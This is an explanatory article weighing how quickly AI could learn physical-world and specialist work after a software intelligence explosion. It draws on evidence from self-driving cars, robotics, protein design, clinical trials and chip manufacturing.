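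Davidson adds that AI companies could test for transfer deliberately, which evolution never did. They could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or a badly designed government IT system. Reed doubts that a company could identify the best algorithm without a realistic range of problems to try it on. Davidson's test would partly answer this objection, because the tasks are very different. But they all run on computers, so an algorithm could pass by making thousands of quick attempts. A stricter test would allow only 20 attempts at each task and add random errors to the results, like those in laboratory experiments.

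### Would four months of recordings be enough?

Even an excellent learner would need some experience of each job. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. The arithmetic is right:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months, or about 333 years

These are working years of 40 hours a week, so the recordings would come to about 690,000 hours. If the workers earned $60,000 a year, their wages for the four months would total $20 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

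The recordings would cover a job broadly enough that a situation each worker meets once in ten years would appear about 33 times. But no recording would last longer than four months, so each would cover at most a ninth of a three-year engineering project. If a decision took a year to prove right or wrong, no recording would show both the decision and its result. Old files could supply some of the missing history.

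The estimate therefore fits bookkeepers, call-centre staff and many nurses, because thousands of people do these jobs in similar ways and most mistakes show up within days or weeks. The estimate doesn't fit research directors or the few specialists who know a particular machine. Davidson accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI would have to shadow the person who has them.

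The four months also don't include the time needed to develop an algorithm that can learn from such material. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson expects a sample-efficient algorithm to cope with messy data, as people do. If he is wrong, somebody would have to label and organise the 690,000 hours first.

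### Cars, robots and proteins

AI developers have already tried to enter several fields where practice happens in the physical world. Their starting data and the speed of their tests differed a great deal:

| Field | Data at the start | Time for one test | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Few usable recordings of driving | Seconds for common mistakes, years for rare crashes | Driverless service in 14 cities after about 20 years |
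| Robotics | Very few recordings of robots at work | Seconds or minutes on a real robot | Fast for walking, slower for skilled hands |
| Protein design | Billions of sequences and over 200,000 measured structures | Usually days or weeks | About 11% of one set of new designs bound their targets |

Sceptics often cite self-driving cars. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the roughly 20 years it took to develop Waymo's cars with the few hours AlphaZero needed to learn chess, and attributes the difference to field trials at each stage of Waymo's development. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons such trials are slow. A company has to wait for its cars to encounter situations they handle badly, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment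 Institute, argues more broadly that there are speed limits at every stage between a method's invention and its widespread use.

Waymo had to collect most of its own data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a study by its researchers, used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by safety drivers. That is about 22,000 times the 20 hours of practice a teenager needs, but less than the amount 1,000 people would record in Davidson's four months.

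Miles are no longer scarce now that Waymo's service is large. Its cars drive about 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so they cover the study's 5.6 million miles about every ten days. The service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and provided about 357,000 rides a week in California that month (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Expansion still takes time. In Dallas, the service took its first riders in February and opened to everyone in August, before driverless testing on the city's freeways had begun (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

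More driving footage doesn't always improve a driving model much. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) trained a model on different numbers of video clips. Increasing the number from 100,000 to 500,000 reduced its error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, but a further increase to 2 million reduced it only to 0.874. The model was small and the amount of training was fixed, so a larger model might have gained more from the extra clips.

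Proving that a self-driving car is safe can take longer than teaching it to drive. Slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet that averaged exactly one death per 100 million miles would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death (e^−3). So a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower than that. Waymo's cars now drive that far in 18 months, but a hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need almost 14 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner, but a better learning algorithm wouldn't make either more informative.

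Simulation has worked better for driving than Reed's argument suggests. *SimScale* (2025) describes earlier work in which driving systems learned by self-play in simulated traffic and then performed well in the real world without further training. Most of these simulators represented traffic abstractly, without realistic camera images. Engineers can write down how cars move and where the lanes are, but not what diners will think of a restaurant.

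Robot developers started with even less data. The internet has many videos of people using their hands, but hardly any include the forces and joint positions that a robot needs to reproduce. In 2016, Google researchers ran up to 14 robot arms for two months to collect about 800,000 attempts at picking up objects, while AlphaZero played about that many games every ten minutes. The arms did learn to grasp unfamiliar objects.

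Training robots in simulation has produced very uneven results. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA used about 20 minutes of computing to train a four-legged robot to cross uneven ground, and the skill transferred to a real robot. In 2019, OpenAI gave a robot hand the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice, but the hand solved a Rubik's Cube in only 60% of attempts from a moderate scramble and 20% from the hardest. Fingers slide over and press on objects in ways that are hard to simulate accurately, while legs mostly push against firm ground. The projects also used different methods, so the tasks may not explain all of the difference.

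Protein designers have had much more data to work with. Biologists have been publishing protein sequences and structures for decades. Microsoft's Dayhoff Atlas, for example, includes the largest open collection of natural proteins and a large set of synthetic ones. A laboratory can also make hundreds of proteins at once and test which attach to a target.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that a general model can now do part of this work. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound IL-17A and only one bound TrkA. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.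 The comparison is rough because the two experiments didn't use the same targets.

GPT-6.2 drew the proteins' shapes, but a specialised program chose the amino acids, and two other programs picked which designs to test. On a different task, predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.93 for the specialised program ESMFold2. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on the proteins' potency or toxicity.

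The result still fits neither side's view well. Reed would not expect a company that concentrates on coding and AI research to also produce a model that is useful for designing proteins, and Davidson says that trained networks transfer badly. But GPT-6's training data probably included a great deal of biology, so the result may have little to do with transfer. It does show how much easier a field is to enter when people have already published its data.

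A low success rate matters less when a laboratory can run its tests side by side. At a success rate of 10.9%, a batch of 26 designs has a 95% chance of containing at least one that binds. If the laboratory tested the same number of designs for each target, the rate for TrkA was about 1.6%, and a batch would need about 190 designs for the same chance. The larger batch costs more but still takes only one round of testing.

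### Which waits can better experiments shorten?

Finding a protein that binds is an early step towards a medicine. Later steps depend on how patients respond, and some of the wait for those responses will remain however good the AI is at learning. Transformer reports that even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that experiments that must be done in sequence will cause delays. Transformer suggests that AI might need to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

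Better planning can shorten many other trials. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to observe 300 heart attacks to compare two groups reliably. If 2% of patients have one each year, a trial with 5,000 patients will take three years. It would take one year with 15,000 patients, or with 5,000 patients at three times the risk. AI could help by finding suitable patients or ruling out weak drugs beforehand. But extra patients can't shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for five years.

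Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how fast a well-organised trial can be. It began in March 2020 and tested several Covid treatments at once in ordinary hospitals. By June it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. The trial was quick partly because it enrolled thousands of people within weeks and had to follow each for only 28 days.

Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about, but this is risky. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to save lives. A trial that measured deaths found that two of the drugs increased them. AI might find more reliable early signs, but researchers would have to check those against long-term results, which don't exist yet for a new kind of treatment.

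### How chip-making affects AI research

AI research itself relies on a slow industry, the one that makes advanced chips. If a shortage of computing stopped a software intelligence explosion, further progress would depend on how fast AI could improve chip design and manufacturing.

Chip design is the easier part, because engineers can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, found unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for Google's AI chips. Engineers could check by computer that the circuit still worked. But a factory still has to make the full chip, and a mistake in the design can delay it by months.

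Manufacturing is harder to learn from a data centre. A wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, typically spends three to five months in an advanced factory and goes through more than a thousand steps. Much of what engineers learn there is very specific, such as which pattern of defects indicates a worn part. TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. If all of them wore cameras, as in Reed's thought experiment, four months of recordings would capture about 27,000 years of experience but follow only about one batch of wafers from start to finish.

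Well-designed experiments can get more information from each batch. Suppose engineers want to test seven changes to a process. They could make one ordinary wafer and seven others with one change each. Or they could give the eight wafers different combinations, chosen so that each change appears on four wafers and is absent from the other four. Each change is then judged by comparing two averages of four wafers, which halves the random error compared with the simpler plan. The simpler plan would need 32 wafers to be as precise. Greater precision makes the engineers less likely to need another batch, which would take months. The method works best when the changes don't affect one another, but in chip-making they often do.

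AI that designed such experiments well could shorten the development of a new process even if it started with little knowledge of manufacturing. It would do less to shorten the time a wafer takes to go through a factory, or the two years or more that companies usually need to build a new factory. Better chip designs could therefore reach AI companies well before a large increase in the number of chips. In the meantime, most of the gains would have to come from more efficient software.

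### Will companies share what they know?

TSMC would also have to agree to the cameras. Many companies refuse to let AI developers train on their data, because their competitors could then buy the resulting AI. Davidson suggests that developers could offer more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate model that only the owner can use. He expects competition to push companies to agree, since a company that refuses may lose out to one that accepts. He guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

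Competition puts much less pressure on TSMC, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Reed thinks organisations with this kind of data have far more power than they realise. Reed also raises the possibility that an AI company that couldn't reach a deal might build its own factories and record its own workers. To make chips, it would first have to hire people who already know how to run a chip factory.
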